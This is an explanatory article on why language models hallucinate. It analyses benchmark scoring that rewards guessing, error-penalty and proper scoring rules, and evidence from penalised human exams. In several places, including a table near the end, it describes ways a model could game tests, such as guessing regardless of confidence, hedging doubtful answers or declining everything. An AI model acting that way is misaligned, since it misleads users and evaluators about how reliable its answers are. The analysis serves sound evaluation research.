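| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | Fixing real software | Patch passes tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | Multiple choice or match | None |

WildBench, the one exception, may discourage abstention more than the other nine tests do. Its grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem in any meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" fits the lower description. On the other nine tests, wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, but on WildBench a wrong answer could score higher than an abstention, so a model could gain by answering even when it was certain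 to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues inferred this from the wording of the instructions and did not submit abstentions to the grader.

Four of the ten tests, including WildBench, use a language model as the grader. Such graders sometimes accept long, incorrect answers, even in mathematics, so a plausible bluff is more likely to earn the point than it should be.

The review covers influential tests, so it is weak evidence about tests in general. The full HELM contains hundreds of tests, and some, such as BBQ, do give credit for "I don't know." The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. But Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, finds that four older, popular tests also give no credit for abstaining: MMLU (knowledge), HellaSwag (common sense), HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

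Adding one test that penalizes errors does little to discourage guessing if the other tests still score only accuracy. Suppose a developer averages ten tests of 100 questions. On each one, the model is unsure about 20 questions and would have a 25% chance of guessing right. Guessing adds 5 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so it gains 5 points on an accuracy test and loses 10 on a test that deducts a point per error. With nine accuracy tests and one penalized test, guessing raises the average by 3.5 points. Abstaining would give the better average only if at least four of the ten tests had the penalty. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the main tests rescored and expect little from adding another hallucination test.

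### A checklist for any test

The same examination works on a test that nobody has reviewed. Most of it requires only the scoring instructions and the published results.

1. Compare the score for an abstention with the score for a wrong answer. If they are equal, a guess cannot lose. If the abstention scores lower, even a hopeless guess pays.
2. Work out what a blind guess earns. It is a quarter of a point with four options and almost nothing for a birthday, so multiple-choice tests inflate the scores of guessers most.
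3. Check how many attempts count. Programming tests such as HumanEval can count a problem as solved if any one of several attempts works. An attempt with a 10% chance of success becomes a 41% chance over five independent attempts.
4. Find out which number determines the ranking. Humanity's Last Exam also publishes a calibration error, but accuracy is its main measure. SimpleQA separates wrong answers from abstentions, yet developers often quote only its accuracy, which its authors did not intend.
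5. Look at the grader. If it is a language model, submit a few confident wrong answers and a few abstentions and see what they score.
6. Look at the answer key. Some questions may have "unknown" as the right answer, and others may have a mistake. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of MMLU's questions. A model that abstains on a faulty question gets nothing, and one that repeats the mistake in the key gets the point.
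7. For any two models, get the shares of right and wrong answers. If the model with more right answers also has more wrong ones, divide the difference in right answers by the difference in wrong ones. The result is the penalty at which the ranking reverses. A test that publishes only accuracy makes this impossible.
8. If the model is available, run it a second time with an instruction to guess whenever it is unsure. If its accuracy rises, as GPT-5-mini's did, the test rewards guessing, since the model has learned nothing in between.

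A test can fail several of these checks and still be a good measure of what a model knows when it tries every question. The score becomes misleading when people use it to choose between models that abstain at different rates.

### Where the false answers come from

Scoring can explain why a model answers when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues separately explain how false answers arise in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They prove that this stage produces errors even if the text contains none.

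The general proof turns the language model into a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate must then be at least about twice the classifier's. The classifier does badly where nothing in the text separates true statements from false ones, as with birthdays, which, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. In those cases, the model must produce falsehoods.

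For such arbitrary facts, the authors derive a floor from how often each fact appears. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose question is answered nowhere else in the training text. The term m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text.

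Suppose a model learns from 100 million statements about birthdays, and 20% of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. If δ is zero, the floor is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%. With only 10,000 statements, the 1.5% term would rise to 90%, and the formula would give no floor.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training text can be used to estimate how many facts the text left out. Alan Turing originated this kind of estimate. If a fifth of the examples so far have appeared only once, then about a fifth of the next examples will be new. Kalai and colleagues observe in their full proof that if a person's birthday never appeared in training, one may as well imagine that the true date is drawn after training ends, because nothing in the training depended on it. Any date the model gives then has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. They also construct a model that memorizes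 every fact it has seen and guesses uniformly on the rest. Its error rate is close to the lower bound, so the bound can't be raised much.

Language models also make errors for reasons other than the rarity of a fact. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK," probably because language models process tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, counted reliably. Models also often invent book and article references, even though most publications appear in many places.

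The floor also does not apply to every system. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but people rarely write that in ordinary text, so its δ is close to 1 and the floor vanishes. The preprint describes a simple program that never hallucinates. It looks up answers in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise abstains.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that every language model must hallucinate on some questions, seemingly the opposite conclusion. Their proof takes a list of all possible models and constructs a set of right answers that differs from each model's replies on at least one question. But they count every reply other than the right answer as a hallucination, including an abstention. The proof therefore shows that no model can know everything, which doesn't rule out a model that says "I don't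 know" when it doesn't.

So errors are to be expected after pretraining, but why later training doesn't replace more of them with abstentions is an open question. Later training can also make a model's confidence less reliable. The preprint reproduces OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. In that stage, a model tries out replies and learns to favor those that earn a reward.

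### Do benchmark scores cause the guessing?

The proof shows which policy scores best on an accuracy test. To connect this result to chatbots' behavior, Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use benchmark scores when they choose data, model designs and training methods, and again when they decide which model to release. At each choice, a version that guesses has a small advantage over one that abstains. OpenAI's blog post states that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" and presents the incentives they create as part of the reason hallucinations persist.

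Some evidence shows that the incentive is real. A simple method for reducing errors lowered the accuracy of all four leading models tested, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Tests designed to measure hallucination have not been as widely adopted, according to a 2025 Stanford report that the preprint quotes. But neither version of the paper documents a developer rejecting a more careful model because of its accuracy.

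The paper's main example even suggests the opposite. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, so the lower score didn't prevent the release of a model that abstains more. One release doesn't show what developers usually do, though, and GPT-5-mini may have made up for the lower score on other tests.

The evidence is much stronger when the same scoring is used as a training reward. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A right answer earned 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0, as on an accuracy test. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. The researchers then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions.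 After training, all four abstained less than before. Three abstained on at most 9% of the questions in any set, and the fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, abstained on 16% of one set and 0% of the other two.

Although the models were trained only on mathematics, the change carried over to factual questions such as where all aliens are located. This is direct evidence that rewarding only right answers can teach a model to answer everything. But every training problem had an answer, so abstaining was never right during training, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that from the effect of the reward.

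Leaderboards and training rewards are easy to confuse because one test can serve as both. Ravikumar separates three points at which guessing can enter: the training reward, the choice of which model to release, and the company's product decisions. A leaderboard influences which model is released. It affects the training reward only if developers also train on the test's questions, as many do with GSM8K. Ravikumar cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on GSM8K made models more likely to try to use software tools they didn't have.

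Human raters are another possible cause. Developers commonly pay people to compare replies, train a reward model to predict which reply people will prefer, and train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical essay, argues that raters mark down replies that admit uncertainty, and that chatbots learn to sound sure as a result.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for a bias against expressions of uncertainty. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. A good reward model should score a wrong answer higher with that phrase than without it, but all five scored it lower. When the researchers added the phrase to right answers, the models' accuracy at picking the right answer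 over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

This pressure toward confident answers would exist even if every leaderboard penalized errors. However, the experiment covers hedged answers, and a reward model might treat a plain "I don't know" differently. Fein and colleagues also did not train a chatbot against these reward models to see how its behavior changed. The preprint also cites work in which training on human preferences reduced false statements, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

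Measurements inside models show that they often have the information they need to abstain. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten open models just before each began its reply, and compared the score of the most likely first word of an answer with that of the most likely first word of an abstention. In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answer score minus the abstention score was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time. Even so, the models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Earlier parts of the network pushed toward answering, and later parts pushed toward abstaining, but often too weakly.

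A small classifier trained on the activity of those parts chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did. It also cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. If training had simply taught the models to guess, needless abstentions should have been rare. Their threshold for answering therefore seems to be badly set, so that they sometimes answer when they should abstain and abstain when they should answer. The study cannot show whether benchmarks, training rewards or raters caused this.

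Critics have raised several objections to the account. Abbott, in *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI*, responds to the blog post with "I don't buy it." InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) notes that people disagree about what a hallucination is. The preprint had already addressed that objection, at least for its pretraining result. Some researchers define a hallucination as a statement with no basis in the training text, whether or not it is false. Because the proof assumes error-free training text, any false statement also lacks a basis in that text, so the floor holds under both definitions.

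Ravikumar accepts that accuracy tests reward guessing but calls changing them "necessary, not sufficient." The results of Shi and colleagues cast doubt on whether the change is necessary. When they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those, three of the four models then abstained on 70% to 99% of the unanswerable test questions, without any change to leaderboards. But accuracy fell by up to 5 points on the four larger mathematics tests and by 3 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems. A developer who trained a model this way would drop in the ranking on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, and the score would not show the benefit to users.

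## Choosing a scoring rule under which honest abstention pays

A test can show the benefit of a well-chosen "I don't know" if it deducts points for wrong answers. The size of the deduction determines how sure a system should be before it answers.

### From the penalty to the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If a system's best answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is:

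p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p × (1 + L) − L

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when this expression is above 0, which happens when:

p > L / (1 + L)

The fraction on the right is the correctness threshold, t. An evaluator who starts from a threshold can find the matching penalty with L = t / (1 − t).

| Error penalty (L) | Correctness threshold (t) | Expected score for an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
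|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

The first row is ordinary accuracy, under which any guess with some chance of success is worth making. Under the rule in the last row, a system should decline some questions that it would probably answer correctly.

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty for a confidence threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds, so under that penalty a system that answered only above 75% confidence would withhold some answers that would raise its expected score.

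The rule makes honest abstention the best policy, but a system can follow that policy only as well as it can estimate its chance of being right. The calibrated system described earlier has 95% confidence in 500 answers and 25% in another 500. At L = 3 it gives only the first 500, gets 475 of them right and scores 475 − 3 × 25 = 400. If it overstated its confidence as 99% and 80%, it would give all 1,000 answers and score 600 − 3 × 400 = −600. It ranks the answers the same way in both cases, so the whole difference comes from calibration.

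C. K. Chow applied the same reasoning to character readers, using losses instead of points. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states Chow's rule as answering when the expected loss from the best answer is below the loss from rejecting. If an error has a loss of 1 and a correct reading has a loss of 0, the expected loss is 1 − p. A rejection loss of 0.25 therefore gives a threshold of 0.75, the same as L = 3.

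Chow's rule can also account for some errors being worse than others, which a single penalty for all errors cannot do. Suppose a system estimates a 60% chance that an elevator's capacity is ten people and a 40% chance that it is eight. Overstating the capacity carries a loss of 5, understating it a loss of 1 and abstaining a loss of 0.7. The expected loss is 0.4 × 5 = 2 for answering "ten" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for answering "eight." The system should answer "eight" because that has the lowest expected loss, even though ten is more likely.

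A correctness threshold is stricter than the equivalent limit on selective risk because it applies to each answer separately, not to the average. Suppose 50 answers each have a 98% chance of being right and another 50 each have an 80% chance. Giving all 100 leads to about 11 errors, so an operator who accepts a selective risk of 11% can release everything. A correctness threshold of 89% would hold back the 50 answers with an 80% chance.

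### Three scales with the same incentive

An evaluator who dislikes negative scores can reward abstentions instead of penalizing errors.

| Scale | Right | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error penalty | 1 | 0 | −L |
| Abstention reward | 1 | t | 0 |
| Centered | 1 − t | 0 | −t |

Subtracting t from every score on the abstention-reward scale gives the centered scale. Dividing the centered scores by 1 − t gives the error-penalty scale, because t / (1 − t) = L. Neither step changes which choice has the higher expected score, so all three scales have the same threshold. For any other set of points, the threshold is (abstention score − wrong-answer score) / (right-answer score − wrong-answer score).

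Kalai and colleagues used the abstention reward in their main experiment because they found it easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A smaller trial with error penalties suggested that the models performed about the same under either rule. People are less consistent, since students leave fewer questions blank when an exam presents the same scoring as points lost from a full mark.

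### Three systems under four penalties

Suppose three systems take the same test of 100 questions. System A answers everything and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. System B abstains on 30 and gets 55 right and 15 wrong. System C abstains on 60 and gets 38 right and 2 wrong.

| | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **60** | 20 | −60 | −300 |
| B | 55 | **40** | 10 | −80 |
| C | 38 | 36 | **32** | **20** |
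| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the three systems, A scores best when the penalty L is below 0.2, B when it is between 0.2 and about 1.3, and C when it is higher. Once L passes 19, a system that declines every question beats all three.

A, B and C could be one system at three settings. Moving from A to B withholds 30 answers, of which 5 (17%) were right. Moving from B to C withholds another 30, of which 17 (57%) were right. The lead changes at the penalties that correspond to thresholds of 17% and 57%, the same as these shares. A batch of answers is worth releasing when the share of right answers in it is above t, the same threshold that applies to a single answer's probability of being right.

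On the abstention-reward scale with t = 0.75, the same systems score 60, 77.5 and 83, the same order as in the L = 3 column. A system that abstained on every question would score 75, so B gained only 2.5 points by answering, even though its 77.5 looks like a good mark. Readers should subtract this always-abstain baseline before interpreting scores on this scale.

The scales also stop being interchangeable when an evaluator averages over several thresholds. On the error-penalty scale, the rows of the table average −70 for A, 6.25 for B and 31.5 for C. On the centered scale, the averages over the same four thresholds are 6.25, 17.4 and 16.5, which puts B narrowly ahead of C. The error-penalty scale magnifies scores at high thresholds, so the L = 9 column dominates its average. On the centered scale, the gap between a right and a wrong answer is one point at every threshold, so it is the better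 choice for averaging unless strict thresholds should count for more.

### Asking for a probability

Under an error penalty, a reply shows only whether the system puts its chance of being right above or below t. At L = 3, right answers given with 76% and 99% confidence earn the same score. An evaluator who wants the probability itself can ask for it, but then needs a scoring rule that doesn't reward exaggeration. Researchers call a rule proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score.

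The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. For an answer that truly has probability p, the expected score is:

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

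The first part of the result doesn't depend on what the system states, and the second is zero only if q = p. If the true chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30 and stating 50% gives 0.25.

Without the squaring, the rule would no longer be proper. Suppose the penalty were simply the distance between q and the outcome. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty would be 0.42 if the system stated 70% but only 0.30 if it stated 100%. The system would do best by claiming certainty about everything more likely than not.

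The Brier score is closely related to error penalties. Suppose an evaluator scores one answer at every threshold from 0 to 1 on the centered scale, and counts the answer as given whenever its stated probability q is above the threshold. The average score is then q − q²/2 if the answer is right and −q²/2 if it is wrong. For q = 0.7, that is 0.455 and −0.245. In both cases, the average is half the difference between the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the Brier score. The same stated probability is therefore best under both measures for a given answer.

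The statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, under mild conditions, every proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a mixture of threshold scores, and that the rules differ only in how they weight the thresholds. Choosing a proper rule therefore also means choosing how much each error penalty counts. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score, another common proper rule, puts much more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, and its penalty for a wrong answer stated with 100% confidence is infinite.

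The Brier score can reward a bad answer when a system chooses both its answer and its confidence. If the best answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating this honestly gives an expected penalty of 0.24. An absurd answer with 0% confidence gives a penalty of 0, the best possible score. The average over thresholds avoids this because it also gives credit for being right. Its expected value for an honest system is p²/2, which is 0.18 for the sensible answer and 0 for the absurd one.

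Having the test-taker spread probabilities over all the possible answers can also close the loophole. In *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness, and Literacy*, Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2026) did this with university students, using a standard intelligence test of 36 visual puzzles with eight options each. Some students had 80 tokens per puzzle to divide among the options, and others had only one. The score was twice the share of tokens on the right option, minus the sum of the squares of all eight shares. The payment was one dollar plus that score in dollars.

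A student who put every token on the right option received $2, and one who put them all on a wrong option received nothing. A student who divided the tokens equally among all eight options received $1.13 whichever option was right. A student who had narrowed the puzzle down to four options and split the tokens equally among them received $1.25 if the right option was one of the four and $0.75 if it wasn't.

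Both groups put about the same average share of tokens on the right answer. But women did much better when they could report degrees of confidence than when they had to choose one option, which suggests that ordinary scoring had not measured part of what they knew.

Proper scoring rules elicit honest probabilities only from people who want the highest expected score. Harrison and colleagues explain that someone who dislikes risk will report a probability for a yes-or-no event that is closer to 50% than the one they believe. With many options, risk aversion flattens the reported probabilities, but Harrison and colleagues consider this effect small at normal levels of risk aversion.

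### A measure without a penalty to choose

Peñas and Rodrigo (2011), in *A simple measure to assess non-response*, proposed a measure called c@1 that needs neither stated probabilities nor a choice of L. For N questions with C right answers and U unanswered questions, it is:

c@1 = (C / N) × (1 + U / N)

Each unanswered question earns partial credit equal to the system's overall accuracy, as if the system would have got that share of them right. A system that answers everything scores its accuracy, and one that answers nothing scores 0. Peñas and Rodrigo wanted to reward systems that leave questions unanswered instead of getting them wrong, while keeping their right answers. A system with 60 right and 40 wrong answers scores 0.60, but it would score 0.72 if it left 20 of the 40 unanswered and kept its 60 right answers.

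Systems A, B and C have c@1 scores of 0.60, 0.715 and 0.608, so B is well ahead. However, the evaluator can't set the threshold for answering, because it depends on the system's own results. On a large test, answering one more question raises the expected c@1 if the chance of being right is above (C/N) / (1 + U/N). That threshold is 42% for B, but only 12% for a weaker system with 20 right answers, 10 wrong answers and 70 abstentions. c@1 thus rewards the weaker system for giving answers that are less likely to be right, which makes it a poor choice where errors do serious harm.

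| Rule | What the system gives | What an honest reply reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | An answer | Its best guess |
| Error penalty or abstention reward | An answer or an abstention | Whether its chance of being right is above t |
| c@1 | An answer or an abstention | Whether its chance is above a threshold set by its own results |
| Brier or another proper rule | An answer and a probability | The probability itself |

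Evaluators who mainly want to study a system's confidence learn most from a proper scoring rule. A penalty for wrong answers directly tests how well the system chooses between answering and saying "I don't know." This matters because many users see only the result of that choice, and a system that states good probabilities when asked may still choose badly.

### Evidence from human exams

Examiners have deducted points for wrong answers for decades. Kalai and colleagues cite India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the American AMC mathematics competitions, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. The traditional deduction is much smaller than the penalties proposed for language models. On a question with k options, it is 1/(k − 1) points, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 1/k, the success rate of a blind guess.

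The SAT, a test for admission to American colleges, took off a quarter of a point for each wrong answer on questions with five options. Math with Bad Drawings' *The Lesson I Learned from Hating on the SAT's Guessing Policy* (2014) explains that blind guessing on five such questions gives one right answer and four wrong ones on average, for a net score of zero. A student who could rule out one option had a 25% chance of guessing correctly, above the 20% break-even point, and would gain on average by guessing. The deduction was meant to cancel the expected gain from blind guessing, so "guessing penalty" was a misleading name for it.

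The College Board dropped the SAT's deduction for wrong answers in 2016. *A better way to fill in those missing bubbles* (2026) argues that people had mistaken the deduction for a penalty on guessing, but acknowledges that it may have confused test-takers. The SAT now counts only correct answers, so test-takers have no reason to leave a question blank.

A penalty for wrong answers can also give different scores to two students who know the same amount, if one is more willing to take risks. Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, tested this on 406 people with practice questions from an SAT history test. Without a penalty, everyone answered every question. With the penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although they knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap.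 Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions got significantly lower scores.

The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. In *The Impact of Penalties for Wrong Answers on the Gender Gap in Test Scores* (2020), Baldiga, by then publishing as Katherine Coffman, and David Klinowski compared results on Chile's national university admission test before and after the country removed the penalty for wrong answers. Women had skipped more questions than men, and the change reduced that gap. It also narrowed the gap in scores, mainly among the strongest test-takers and in mathematics, social science and chemistry. Because the change applied to everyone at once, the comparison assumes that nothing else altered these gaps at the same time.

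A mistake in Chile showed that instructions affect how often students leave questions blank. While the penalty for wrong answers was still in force, 439 students received a language test with instructions saying there was no penalty. *Liceo de San Bernardo*, a notice from CRUCH, the council of Chilean universities, reports that these students left significantly fewer questions blank. The council decided to score their tests without the deduction, to match the instructions.

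The effect doesn't depend on negative points. Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2021), in *Brave boys and play-it-safe girls*, analyzed about 10,000 mathematics tests in which blanks earned points on half the questions and scored the same as errors on the other half. Each participant faced both rules, so the comparison did not depend on differences in ability between groups. Girls left more questions blank than boys when blanks earned points, and this lowered their scores.

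Other evidence is more favorable to penalties. *Gender Differences in Academic Performance* reports a randomized experiment with more than 500 students that varied which questions on a microeconomics final exam in Spain carried a penalty. Women did better than men on both parts of the exam, and their lead was larger on the part with penalties. Risk aversion affected which questions students answered but not their overall scores.

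Penalties also make scores more precise by discouraging guessing, which adds noise. VoxEU's *Precision versus bias multiple choice exams* estimates that raising the penalty from 0.25 to 1 point improves precision as much as lengthening an exam from 45 to 70 questions, and finds that differences in risk aversion matter little. Together, these studies show that penalties change who answers, but whether they also distort the final scores seems to depend on the exam and the people taking it.

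Giving credit for partial knowledge may reduce the problem. In elimination testing, students cross out the options they believe are wrong instead of picking one. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* reports that students left fewer blanks than under a penalty for wrong answers. It also reports that elimination testing reduced the difference between men and women on an exam where the penalty had produced one, but did not raise average grades.

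### What carries over to models

A language model's penalized score also depends on its knowledge and how readily it answers. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini had almost the same accuracy on SimpleQA when told to guess, but without that instruction their net scores were −4.8 and −56.2 per 100 questions.

Such a gap may be unfair to a student, because an exam is supposed to measure knowledge. But an evaluator may want to measure it in a model, since users will get the errors of a model that answers too readily. To compare only what models know, the evaluator can use their accuracy from a run in which they are told to guess.

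Students and models probably skip questions for different reasons. A student may leave a blank because they dislike risk, while a model's tendency to abstain comes largely from its training, and a developer can change it. The gender findings therefore have no direct counterpart for models.

A penalty for wrong answers makes multiple-choice scores more precise by reducing the role of luck. Luck plays little role in open-ended questions, where the penalty's purpose is to count the harm of a false answer.

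The Chilean mistake has a close parallel in model testing. If an evaluator deducts points without telling the model, the model may be following a different rule from the one used to score it. The result still shows how well the model's usual behavior would suit someone who applies that penalty, but not whether the model could have adapted to it. To test that, the evaluator has to state the rule in the question.

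### No single penalty fits every use

Wrong answers do more harm in some settings than in others. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. They also note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without giving numbers. Every positive value of L fits that ranking, so the ranking doesn't determine whether A, B or C comes first.

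A penalty of 1 is a common compromise. It gives the net score, which Kalai and colleagues trace to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. They consider its 50% confidence threshold arguably better than the zero threshold of accuracy tests, but not right for every use. Someone looking for ideas to check may prefer a lower threshold, and someone who will act on an answer without checking it may need a much higher one.

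If a test doesn't state its penalty, a model has to use the same threshold whatever the penalty turns out to be. Kalai and colleagues observe that no model will then be best for every penalty unless it is always right. Evaluators can publish the shares of right and wrong answers so that each reader can compute a score with a suitable penalty. They can also report scores at several penalties, as in the table for A, B and C.

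A high penalty for wrong answers magnifies the effect of errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong on 6 of 100 questions, a system that gives the true answer to every question will score 94 on accuracy but only 94 − 54 = 40 at L = 9. A high penalty also magnifies the effect of chance. System C scores 20 at L = 9 with two errors, but would score 0 if two of its right answers had been wrong. A test with a high penalty therefore needs a more accurate answer key and more questions.

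### When declining everything wins

A system beats the always-abstain baseline, which scores 0, only if its accuracy on the questions it answers is higher than t. B is right on 79% of its answers, which is enough at L = 3 but not at L = 9. On a hard test, every real system may fail to beat that baseline.

This happened with four leading models from 2025 on SimpleQA. The other figures in this table follow from their published scores at L = 0 and L = 1, on questions that didn't mention scoring.

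| Model | Right | Wrong | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 | Penalty at which the score reaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 43 | −13 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 5 | −83 | 1.1 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 2 | −92 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 7 | −53 | 1.2 |

At L = 3, a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have come first with a score of 0. The models had not been told about the penalty, but when Kalai and colleagues stated the rule in each question, all four still scored below 0 at L = 3 and L = 9.

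If a model is told the scoring rule, a clearly negative score is evidence of overconfidence, because the model could have scored 0 by always abstaining. Such a model can still be more useful than a program that always abstains. Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of the questions correctly, which is valuable to anyone who can check the answers or tolerate some errors. Its low score means only that people for whom each error cancels three correct answers should not rely on the model to decide when to answer.

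Comparisons between two negative scores can also mislead. System A scores −60 at L = 3. If it withheld half of its answers at random, it would get about 30 right and 20 wrong and score −30, even though it had become no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Random withholding can improve a system's ranking this way only when its score is below the always-abstain baseline of 0, because above the baseline it lowers the score. An evaluator who finds every system below 0 should show the baseline in the results and add scores at penalties low enough for the systems to score above it.

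## Grading non-answers and reading published benchmark scores

To deduct points for wrong answers, a test has to distinguish them from abstentions. Open-ended tests usually do this with a grading model, a language model that takes the question, the reference answer and the reply, and returns a grade.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, sorts responses into four grades. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) illustrate the grades with a question about the heating value of coal coke, for which the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton.

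| Grade | Example reply | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24.8 | 1 |
| Partly right | 25 | 0 |
| Wrong | 28.0 | −1 |
| Not attempted | Not certain without checking a source | 0 |

### Hedges, evasions and the grader's mistakes

Tests differ most in how they grade hedged replies. Under OpenAI's grading instructions for SimpleQA, the grader ignores the hedge and grades the accompanying answer. The instructions for AA-Omniscience include an example reply to a question about who proposed a thought experiment. The reply is "I don't know", followed by a suggestion that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reference answer is Ginet, but the grader must mark the reply as not attempted because it includes an admission of not knowing.

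The difference can be large. Suppose a system gets 50 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and abstains on 10. Of its 40 least certain answers, 10 are right and 30 are wrong. If it puts "I don't know, but it could be" in front of those 40, its SimpleQA grades stay the same. Under the AA-Omniscience rule, it would have 40 right, 10 wrong and 50 not attempted, and its net score would rise from 10 to 30. Users would still see the same guesses, but with a warning that some users would heed.

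A model may fail to answer a question without saying so, by discussing the topic in general terms or returning an empty reply. AA-Omniscience counts omissions, empty replies and refusals as not attempted, so a model whose safety rules block a medical question gets the same grade as one that admits it doesn't know the answer. A test with only two grades, right and wrong, counts all of these replies as errors.

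Written grading rules can also conflict. Under the AA-Omniscience instructions, "100.2 million" is right when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partly right when the reference is 28. The instructions define a partly right answer as accurate but not detailed enough, yet mark "1.5" as wrong for a software version whose full number is 1.5.0. They also require numbers to match to the last significant figure, but accept 1.75 meters for someone who is 1.73 meters tall.

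Jackson and colleagues compared several grading models with human graders and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with them best. Anyone who relies on a grading model can do a similar check by grading a few hundred replies by hand, including extra hedged ones. If the grader mistakenly marks 1% of all replies as wrong, the net score falls by 1 point when those replies were abstentions and by 2 points when they were right.

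Multiple-choice tests can avoid the problem by listing abstention as an option. Artificial Analysis includes a version of Humanity's Last Exam with this option in an index for models that make decisions.

### What the main tests reward

Besides SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam, two tests from Meta are useful for judging abstention. CRAG (2024) tests systems that retrieve documents before they answer, and AbstentionBench (2025) tests whether models notice that a question has no answer.

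| Test | Main measure | What abstaining earns | How a system could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Accuracy, or F-score | 0, but an error lowers the F-score more | Guess even when the chance of being right is low |
| CRAG | Average of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1 | 0 | Give a vaguer answer that is safer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Accuracy | 0, the same as an error | Answer everything |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Calibration error | No separate credit | State the same confidence every time |
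| AbstentionBench | Share of unanswerable questions declined | Full credit on those questions | Decline everything |
| AA-Omniscience | Net score | 0 | Put "I don't know, but" before doubtful answers |
| AA-Omniscience | Hallucination rate | The best possible rate, if the system always abstains | Decline everything |

### SimpleQA's F-score

SimpleQA has two basic measures, accuracy and "correct given attempted," which is 100% minus selective risk. Because neither is enough alone, Wei, Karina and colleagues, who introduced the test in 2024, combined the two into an F-score, their harmonic mean. With C right answers and E wrong ones out of N questions, it simplifies to:

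F = 2C / (N + C + E)

GPT-5-mini, with 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, has an F-score of 32.0 / 136.8, or 23.4%. It ranks above o4-mini, which has an F-score of 20.9% despite its higher accuracy.

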